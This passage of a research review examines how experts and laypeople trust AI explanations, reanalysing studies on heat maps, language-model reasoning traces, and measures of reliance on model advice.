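Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on plausibility and laypeople on faithfulness. The results support the conclusion about experts well. Doctors and students who knew the subject trusted models with plausible explanations more, by 0.95 to 1.81 points across the three tasks. Students showed this effect after a lesson on butterfly wings, so it does not require years of professional training. People seem to use whatever relevant knowledge they have.

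The conclusion about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons that tested it was significant, and that was for the doctors judging male and female butterflies. The students' trust hardly changed with the faithfulness of the X-ray explanations. When the highlight was plausible, the doctors responded to faithfulness more than the students did (0.82 points against 0.32), though the doctors' result (p = 0.0026) was not significant after correction for the number of tests. It is therefore wrong to say that the doctors ignored faithfulness.

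The paper also has two statistical problems. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and give the corrected threshold, 0.05/36, as 0.0001, when it is about 0.0014. They marked p-values as high as 0.00077 as significant, which fits the correct threshold, so the mistake seems to affect only the text. For the doctors' main result, the effect of plausibility on their X-ray ratings, the appendix gives test statistics of 5.78 and 4.50. It gives the same two numbers for one group in the monarch and viceroy task, although the average effects were different. One pair is probably a copying error, so the exact p-values for the doctors are uncertain.

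The paper also describes an odd rule for choosing laypeople, which kept only those who misclassified all four images. Someone guessing between two answers would do that one time in 16. A person who gets all four wrong may have a mistaken theory about the task, and people with mistaken theories can still find a highlight plausible or implausible.

### Whether the doctors made a mistake

Han and colleagues call the doctors' reliance on plausibility a cognitive bias and argue that users should confirm that an explanation is faithful before interpreting it. Their study design makes it possible to check how far the doctors went wrong.

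When the explanation was faithful, a highlight in the wrong place was evidence that the classifier relied on something irrelevant. Doctors already know which parts of an X-ray distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung, so they had little reason to think the classifier had discovered something new. Although it was 97% accurate, it might fail on images from another hospital if it relied on something irrelevant, so the drop of 1.81 points was defensible.

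When the explanation was unfaithful, the highlight showed almost nothing about how the classifier worked, so its location should have made little difference to the doctors' trust. Yet their trust was 1.11 points lower when the highlight was in the wrong place. This is the best evidence of bias in the experiment, but the doctors had only just learned what an F-score was and may not have known how much weight to give it. The effect of plausibility was also smaller than with faithful explanations, so the doctors seem to have discounted the highlight somewhat, but not enough.

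The researchers also asked participants whether they preferred accurate or interpretable models in medicine. Of the 21 doctors who answered, six chose accuracy, three chose interpretability and 12 said that it depends. Those 12 stressed that accuracy matters more in some clinical situations, especially where medical knowledge is limited. Their answer suggests that they would tolerate a strange explanation more readily if the task were to discover something new, but the experiment did not include such a task.

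### Finding a familiar reason in a heat map

An expert may also find an explanation more plausible than is justified. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) points out that a heat map shows which region of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but not which feature in that region. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma and the heat map highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist sees a feature there that she associates with melanoma and assumes that the model used it. The model may instead have used a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same region.

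This is a form of confirmation bias, and it can hide real discoveries as well as faults. If a model had found a new sign of melanoma close to a known one, the dermatologist would probably assume it had used the known sign. If she recognised nothing in the highlighted region, she would not know what the model had used, so she could not tell a new sign from an error.

Chanda and colleagues try to close this gap with a system that gives specific reasons, in terms dermatologists use, for calling a lesion a melanoma or a harmless mole. They report that these reasons agreed strongly with the dermatologists' own. In a three-phase study, dermatologists had more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the AI when they used this system than when they used a conventional one that gave no reasons.

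In that comparison, the dermatologists went from no explanation to one that resembled their own thinking, so we can't tell how much of the extra trust came from the resemblance and how much from having an explanation at all. Experts can more easily check an explanation in familiar terms, but those terms are poorly suited to describing a pattern that dermatologists have not yet named.

### What clinicians say they want

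Experts do not always say they need an explanation to match their view. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. The interviewers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three main factors behind each warning.

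The clinicians saw two cases in which the warning was correct but two explanation methods gave different results. In one case, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. In the other, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians did not consider these differences a major concern as long as the warnings were accurate.

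The clinicians did say that agreement with their own reasoning contributed to their trust, along with accuracy, reliability and how well the tool fitted into their work. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help to establish trust at first but matter less once clinicians have learned that a tool is useful.

The doctors in the X-ray experiment seem less tolerant than the intensive care staff, since they marked down models that they knew to be 97% accurate. One possible reason is that the intensive care staff already knew the warning in front of them was right, so a poor explanation gave them no reason to doubt it, though it might have made them doubt the next one. The interviews also recorded opinions rather than decisions. Eleven of the 14 clinicians had used computerised decision aids, but none of those aids used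 AI, so the clinicians were largely predicting how they would react to a kind of tool they had never relied on.

### Expertise outside medicine

Outside medicine too, expertise tends to go with lower trust. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built a decision aid and found in an online experiment that users with more expertise trusted it less. They suggest that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for people who know little about the subject.

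Experts can trust a system less than beginners do without being biased, because someone who often outperforms the system should trust it less. To show bias, researchers would have to find that experts distrust the system more than its record justifies, or distrust it as much when it is right as when it is wrong.

An experiment on lending comes closer to making that distinction. Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that domain knowledge lowers trust, but its participants were not experts. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, asked them to invest in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market with the help of an AI assistant. Participants who also had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as useful trusted the assistant less, and relied on it less when it was wrong. The knowledge helped them avoid some overreliance,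 which a general prejudice against the assistant would not explain as well.

It is unclear whether access to domain knowledge made participants better investors. Dikmen and Burns report no effect on overall performance. Dikmen's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants, and reports that those with access to domain knowledge performed better. In both accounts, participants with this access relied less on wrong advice.

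Experts' trust may also depend on when a system makes its mistakes. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants reviewed an image classifier that explained its outputs. Its accuracy was the same for everyone, but some people saw its errors early and others saw them late. Early errors lowered experts' trust for the rest of the session, while experts who saw correct outputs first adjusted their trust during the session. The experiment involved real errors, but explanations that merely look wrong might have a similar effect. If so, an expert who sees an unfamiliar pattern early might be less willing to consider later ones.

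Some experts benefit from seeing that a model's logic differs from their own. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts made a series of predictions for money and could hand any of them to an AI. Some first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. According to the paper, these experts judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. They improved mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from theirs.

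This result suggests that experts don't simply reject whatever contradicts them. The divergence between the AI's explanation and their own knowledge seems to have led them to reconsider how good their judgement was. They didn't necessarily accept the AI's patterns as true, because an expert can delegate a prediction to the AI without believing the reason behind it.

### When rejecting an implausible explanation is sound

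How much an expert should mark down a strange explanation depends partly on the task. As the earlier Bayesian example showed, strangeness is strong evidence against a model in a well-understood task but weak evidence in a discovery task. It also depends on how well supported the belief that the pattern contradicts is. Doctors often miss early dementia, so a model could well discover something about it, but neurologists still have excellent grounds for thinking that not knowing the date is a bad sign. Doctors had weaker grounds for their confidence in the drugs for heart rhythm disturbances, because that confidence rested on a theory of how the drugs worked and not on trials of whether patients lived longer.

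It also matters whether a model that fits expert knowledge is equally accurate. Pazzani and colleagues write that they could tolerate violations of medical expectations if accuracy required them, and that such violations might lead to new insights by giving researchers something to explain. On the dementia data, the restricted rules were as accurate on average as the others. If they had been less accurate, the neurologists would have had a reason to reconsider their expectations. However, average accuracy may not reveal a pattern that matters only for a small group of patients.

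The restricted program could not have made such a discovery, because it excluded wrong-way conditions however strong their statistical support. Pazzani and colleagues planned to let the program use one when no other condition was informative enough. Researchers still build clinical expectations into models, as *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) does for prostate cancer. In the pneumonia project, requiring the model to treat asthma as raising the risk of death would have removed the dangerous rule but also hidden the evidence that asthmatics did well under intensive care.

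An expert also has to separate what she believes from what she does about it. Suppose that acting on a pattern brings a benefit B if it is real and a harm C if it is false, and that she thinks it is real with probability p. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

Suppose B is 10 and C is 30, so p must exceed 0.75. If she thinks the pattern has a 0.64 chance of being real, acting on it at once is worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 30 = −4.4 on average. She is right not to act, even though she thinks the pattern is probably real.

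Suppose a study costing 2 would settle the question. She would act only if the pattern proved real, so the study is worth 0.64 × 10 − 2 = 4.4 on average, while ignoring the pattern is worth nothing. If she put the chance that it was real at only 0.1, the study would be worth −1 and she should ignore the pattern. Experts who mark down an implausible explanation miss a discovery when they stop there even though a check would have been worth its cost.

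The doctors on the pneumonia project could call the asthma pattern probably true without having to act on it. The experiments with neurologists and other doctors did not offer this option. The neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow a rule in screening, and the other doctors chose whether to recommend or reject a model. A low rating could mean that a neurologist thought the rule was false, or that they thought it might be true but would not use it on patients yet.

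## How people judge explanations they have no means to check

Unlike the doctors, the students who looked at chest X-rays had no medical knowledge to compare a highlighted region with. People in this position can still notice how long an explanation is, how fluently it reads, how sure it sounds and whether it contradicts itself. They can also consider whether the answer seems likely.

A cue of this kind helps only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

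P(cue | right answer) / P(cue | wrong answer).

If a model writes equally long explanations for its right and wrong answers, readers have no good reason to trust longer explanations more.

### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

One way to find out how much an explanation's content matters is to show people an explanation that has nothing to do with the prediction. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did this with heat maps. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs, in most cases with a model's guess on the screen. Some participants also saw a heat map, which was one of three kinds:

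- A good map came from the model that had made the guess, and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face.
- A spurious map came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. It often marked the background as well as the face.
- A random map marked patches near the edge of the picture.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanation out of 7 |
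|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Model's guess and a good map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Model's guess and a spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Model's guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate. The kind of map made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how closely they followed the model. (Chu and colleagues call the second measure "trust", but it measures reliance.) Some participants noticed the maps were odd. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct. Participants in the income experiment had also judged the answer far more than the reason.

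These results do not rule out an effect of bad maps. Each group had only about 83 people, and the confidence interval shows that random maps could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's. The rating question also combined whether the explanations were easy to understand with whether they seemed reasonable. Still, people know what an ageing face looks like, so they had some means of telling that a patch of wall was irrelevant.

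*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that are harder to check. Its 162 participants saw short lists of measurements and predicted whether a person was at high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day somewhere in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. After each prediction they saw the output of a system called SAL3 and could change their answer. SAL3 actually chose its outputs at random, and the researchers selected cases on which it was right half the time.

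One group saw only SAL3's prediction, while the other also saw an explanation that a separate program had generated to justify whatever SAL3 had predicted. One explanation was that 86.36% of people with similar values for age, glucose level and other features were at low risk of a stroke.

When SAL3 disagreed with them, participants who saw explanations had about twice the odds of switching to its prediction (odds ratio 2.18, 95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). They were also more confident in their final predictions and more likely to say they trusted the system. People who were less confident at the start switched much more often. In the fitted model, people with no confidence in their own prediction switched about 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one, while confident people switched about 10% and 14% of the time. Sadeghi and colleagues had expected explanations to affect the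 least confident people most, but found no significant evidence of this.

The explanations revealed nothing about how SAL3 worked, but their percentages came from real records and so contained information about the true rule, f. If 86% of similar people are at low risk, that is a fair reason to predict low risk. When fewer than 60% of similar cases supported SAL3's prediction, the program instead listed the features that would have to change for the prediction to change. Across the experiment's 12 cases, SAL3 was right in four of the six that came with a percentage and two of the six that came with a list of changes. Sadeghi and colleagues analysed switches to right and wrong predictions together, so their results show that the explanations persuaded people, but not how often the explanations misled them.

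### Length, tone and consistency

Language models write explanations in ordinary prose, which gives readers more information than a heat map does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, and the researchers expected most participants to lack the expertise to answer the academic ones alone. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, which was between 50% and 63% on the selected questions.

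Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to express doubt in line with the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' usual wording had not conveyed this probability.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychology research finding that people favour longer and more detailed explanations, and that superficial features sway them more when they have little time or prior knowledge. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson of reasoning that a doctor would recognise as flawed. Expertise may not fully protect against this, though, because in a test of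 six radiologists, reported in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), confidence in the model's wrong outputs tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested tone and consistency together. Each of the 800 participants saw a scene, presented as a picture with a short text, and read one explanation of a model's moral judgement about it. The researchers took sound explanations and damaged some of them in one of three ways. They also varied how certain the wording sounded, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt".

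| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Trust out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Left out a necessary step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Confident wording reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but it hardly changed trust ratings, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect. Participants were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary readers, who get no such prompt, may well catch fewer errors.

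Readers can spot a contradiction in the text itself, and participants could check an invented detail against the picture. But to notice an omission, readers have to know what should have been there. Misleading patterns often involve omissions. The asthma rule, for example, contained no contradiction or invented fact, but it left out the intensive care.

An obvious contradiction in an explanation does not put everyone off. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. Three of the 12 explanations the researchers had generated for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures,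 about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half.

Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that came with consistent explanations and 69.7% of those that came with contradictory ones. The researchers did not insert the contradictions into otherwise identical texts, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the gap.

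Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence than finding one. All 12 explanations for right answers were consistent, but so were nine of the 12 for wrong answers. The likelihood ratio for consistency is therefore 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, which raises a 50% chance that the answer is right to only 57%.

### Exam problems that participants could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the most direct test of explanations that users can't check. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves.

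Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer only.
- The answer and the full reasoning trace, meaning the text that R1 had produced on its way to the answer.
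- The answer and a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial systems show.
- The answer and a one-sided argument that it was correct.
- The answer and arguments both for and against it.

Other models wrote the summaries and arguments. Palod and colleagues measure false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a user accepts as correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
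|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, although they write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge the contradiction in a footnote and suggest that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. They report no significance tests in the results section.

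Some of the confusion comes from the measure. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accept and r is the share of right answers that they accept, then with equal numbers of each

false trust = w / (w + r).

False trust can therefore fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they accept enough additional right ones. This happened with the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 54% to 58% and acceptance of right answers from about 60% to 74%.

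The share of wrong answers accepted is a better measure of how often people were fooled. It also follows from the paper's separate figures for accuracy and recall, where recall is the share of right answers accepted:

w = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

By this calculation, people accepted about 53% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone (1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538), 58% when they saw a one-sided argument, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. (The 54.2% in the table differs slightly, apparently because the paper's tables count different numbers of participants.) By this measure, only the one-sided argument made people accept noticeably more wrong answers than the answer alone did, an increase of four or five points.

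Palod and colleagues also conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the table shows that the full trace helped about as much. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted right answers 20.8 points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 21.0 points for people who saw the full trace and about 6 for those who saw the answer alone. Readers of the trace accepted more answers of both kinds, so the two-sided explanation is preferable when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

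All of these differences could be due to chance. The percentages for the answer alone and the two-sided explanation are consistent with 24 participants in each group, accepting 52 of 96 wrong answers with the answer alone and 45 of 96 with the two-sided explanation. If every judgement is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 7 points in favour of the answer alone to 21 points in favour of the two-sided explanation. Each person made several judgements, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

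Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Each cell below gives accuracy, then false trust.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| One-sided argument | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
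| Full trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

The last column comes closest to the situation of a user facing an unfamiliar pattern. There, the full trace did best on both measures, and the one-sided argument barely changed false trust compared with no explanation. The two-sided explanation did best among people who thought they might solve the problem. However, the paper does not give the size of these groups, and some were tiny. The 61.5% accuracy among people who knew the answer would fit 8 correct judgements out of 13, and one more correct judgement would then have raised it by about 8 points. The ranking of the explanations within each column is therefore very uncertain.

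Participants said the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full traces. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments. It was given only the problem and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer. The trace may not be a faithful account either, but R1 produced it while working on the problem.

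People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The published percentages imply that about 45% of answers with helpful traces were wrong, against 56% of the rest, so helpfulness only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct. Someone who accepted every answer with a helpful trace and rejected the rest would have been right about 55% of the time. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

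### True answers that people find unlikely

Most of these experiments focus on whether people accept wrong answers. With unfamiliar patterns, people can also make the opposite mistake and reject something true because it seems strange. Kim and colleagues come closest to testing this. They took facts from two *Weird But True* children's books and kept 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the right answer was the less expected one for most people.

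The researchers varied whether Theta's response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

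When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed more often with wrong answers, which seemed more plausible to them, than with correct ones. Adding an explanation raised agreement with surprising but correct answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by nearly 5 points, though the paper reports no significant difference between the two effects. People could not tell good reasons from bad ones, rating how well the explanation justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

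Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which explanations did not do. This fits the theory of Chen and colleagues, because a linked page provides evidence about the world that does not come from the model. But the benefit was modest. Averaged over right and wrong responses, participants answered 44.5% of questions correctly with Theta's answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources.

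One reason may be that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened links. Even people who read evidence can be overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages, model explanations or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when their judgements were wrong, and it was higher with retrieved passages than with explanations alone.

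Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71.4% of participants wrote a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 28.2% did if there was one. The figures for wrong answers were similar. Someone shown an unfamiliar pattern may need to ask such a question, for instance whether the pattern holds in other data.

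Kim and colleagues tested surprising facts, which a user can look up. Theta's explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but did not describe how a model had found it. The exam study also used questions that most participants could not answer correctly, but the right answers followed from standard textbook methods. Neither experiment tested a valid but puzzling cue, such as the word "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews. To measure how often people wrongly reject such a cue, researchers would have to mix real and spurious patterns that look equally strange and show them to people who cannot tell which are real.

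## When people follow, question or override the model

Kim and colleagues counted how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, but someone who agrees with an assistant may already have believed the answer. Researchers test whether advice changes a decision by asking people for their own answer first, then showing them the model's and letting them choose again.

### Measuring reliance

On a yes-or-no question, a person and a model who disagree cannot both be wrong. Two rates describe what people do in these cases:

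S = (wrong first answers switched to correct advice) / (all wrong first answers that met correct advice)

K = (correct first answers kept against wrong advice) / (all correct first answers that met wrong advice)

Underreliance is 1 − S and overreliance is 1 − K. Someone who always follows the model has S = 1 and K = 0, and someone who never does has S = 0 and K = 1. Neither person distinguishes good advice from bad, so S + K − 1 is zero for both. This figure is positive when people switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice, and it grows with the difference.

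Trust can rise while this figure stays the same. In the invented example below, people disagree with a model 40 times, and each side is right 20 times.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust out of 7 when the model is right | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Trust out of 7 when the model is wrong | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Switched to correct advice (S) | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Kept a correct answer (K) | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
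| Final answers correct | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The explanation raises trust by one point whether the model is right or wrong. People gain four correct answers when the model is right and lose four when it is wrong. If the model had been right in 30 of the 40 disagreements and people had followed it at the same rates, they would have given 22 correct answers without the explanation and 26 with it. Greater trust can therefore improve results without being better calibrated, as long as the model is usually right when it and the person disagree.

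In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) collected data of this kind and analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. After a first choice, participants saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15 students. Some also saw which facts had counted for and against the suggestion, shown as highlights, a bar chart or a written text. The table converts some of the published percentages into S and K.

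| Participants | S | K | S + K − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 66% | 14 points |
| New to AI, text explanation | 76.7% | 26.7% | 3 points |
| Experienced with AI, text explanation | 51.1% | 63.1% | 14 points |
| Experienced with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 41.0% | −6 points |

People new to AI switched to the AI's suggestion about three quarters of the time when they read a text explanation, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced people who saw bar charts switched slightly more often to wrong suggestions than to right ones. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance. For people new to AI, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as without one (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7). Spillner and colleagues describe this as being 6.5 times as likely to switch, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities.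 If 40% would have switched without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 implies that about 81% would switch with one.

### What people think about as they decide

S and K show what people did but not why. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a model. (The lead author is not the Chen of *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*.) Half the participants judged from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon and teacher.

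Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions. For eight cases, they also saw LIME weights for each feature. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many of the model's mistakes, so the model was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

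Participants drew on intuitions about the outcome, the features and the limits of AI. When their intuition about the outcome was strong, they often ignored a model that contradicted it. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn well and overrode a prediction of low income. When a strong intuition matched the prediction, people sometimes accepted it without reading the explanation. Those with a weak intuition checked the explanation for signs of a mistake, and usually accepted the prediction if they found none or could not understand the explanation.

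Intuitions about features could lead people either to doubt a prediction or to accept it. One participant noticed that the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and took this as evidence against its answer of "professor". In another case, the same participant saw medical words highlighted beside the prediction "professor", realised that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction.

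Participants also overrode the model when they saw signs that it was unreliable. Some discounted predictions in which gender had a large weight. A few noticed that the weights for and against a prediction nearly cancelled out. Far more noticed when the model had misclassified the similar cases on the screen.

| | Income, feature weights | Income, similar cases | Biographies, feature weights | Biographies, similar cases |
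|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (S) | 70.6% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| Kept a correct answer (K) | 42.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| Corrected an answer when both had been wrong | 4.0% | 28.6% | 9.1% | 21.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.6% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Without the model, participants were right about 60% of the time on each task. Showing them feature weights barely raised their accuracy, while showing them similar cases raised it above the model's. Each S and K in the table is based on only 14 to 24 decisions, and Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat the statistics as exploratory.

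S and K leave out the cases in the third row because the person and the model had both been wrong. On the income task, they had given the same wrong answer, so people could not use disagreement with the model as a sign of error. People still corrected 6 of 21 such answers when they saw similar cases, compared with 1 of 25 when they saw feature weights.

The true answers to the similar cases accounted for much of the difference. Across both tasks, the model had misclassified both similar cases in 23 of the 78 decisions where its prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants reached the correct answer in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 where the model was wrong. They could use the model's errors on the similar cases as a warning without knowing which features matter, because those cases were a small test of the model with known outcomes.

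People who knew little about the task seem to have gained the most. The five participants who did worst alone went from 43.8% correct to 70.0% with similar cases, but only to 52.5% with feature weights. People chosen for a poor first score tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, but that would affect both figures, so it does not explain the gap between them.

Whether examples help depends partly on which ones people see. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, in which similar cases did not improve decisions more than feature weights did. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model had classified correctly, so participants never saw the most useful warning, a similar case that the model had got wrong.

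Feature weights seem to have done harm by leading people away from their own judgement. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". In 10 of the biography decisions, participants who had been right on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing feature weights. In four of those cases, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but accepted the prediction anyway. Users who assume that the model knows better can therefore overrely on it even when its explanation seems odd to them.

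Participants also made the opposite mistake, though rarely. When the participant and the model had both been right, participants who saw feature weights abandoned the correct answer in 6 of 95 decisions, mainly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation. No participant who saw similar cases did so.

Participants' preferences did not reliably match what helped them. Ten preferred similar cases and eleven preferred feature weights, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights had made better decisions with similar cases. Most of the 26 participants were highly educated and experienced with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them pay closer attention than usual.

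### Reading an explanation only after a disagreement

Spillner and colleagues found by accident that people may give explanations little attention. They hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. They meant it to catch people who were not taking the study seriously, but 87% of participants missed it.

These participants were not simply careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who decided within seconds were no less accurate than the rest. But the hidden instruction came with the easiest student in the set, for whom the AI's suggestion matched every participant's first choice. Across the whole study, people spent about 54% as long on their second choice when the AI's suggestion matched their first as when it did not.

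For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. Participants saw a prototype that rated a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed, and used LIME to show which factors mattered. One clinician described the same habit. They would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and they did not, but doubted they would click on it if the two ratings matched.

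That is one person's prediction about a mock-up whose risk levels did not come from a running model, so the reading times are better evidence. Other clinicians in the study had a different reason to read explanations. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. A LIME weight alone cannot support this, because it describes how the model calculates risk and not what would happen if the clinic arranged transport, and the asthma rule failed for a similar reason.

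Reading explanations only after disagreeing with the model saves time, and an explanation can most easily change a decision when there is a disagreement. But people then miss unfamiliar patterns behind the predictions they agree with. Suppose a reader already suspects that a hotel review is fake, and a model labels it fake because of the word "Chicago". She has no reason to look at the highlighted word, so she will not learn from the cue if it is valid or object to it if it is spurious. As a result, a model can make correct predictions for a bad reason in hundreds of cases before a disagreement leads anyone to check.

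### Outputs that violate expectations

People tend to deviate from a model's output when it surprises them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how well the person suited the job. Three estimates were accurate, and the researchers set the other three 40% too low.

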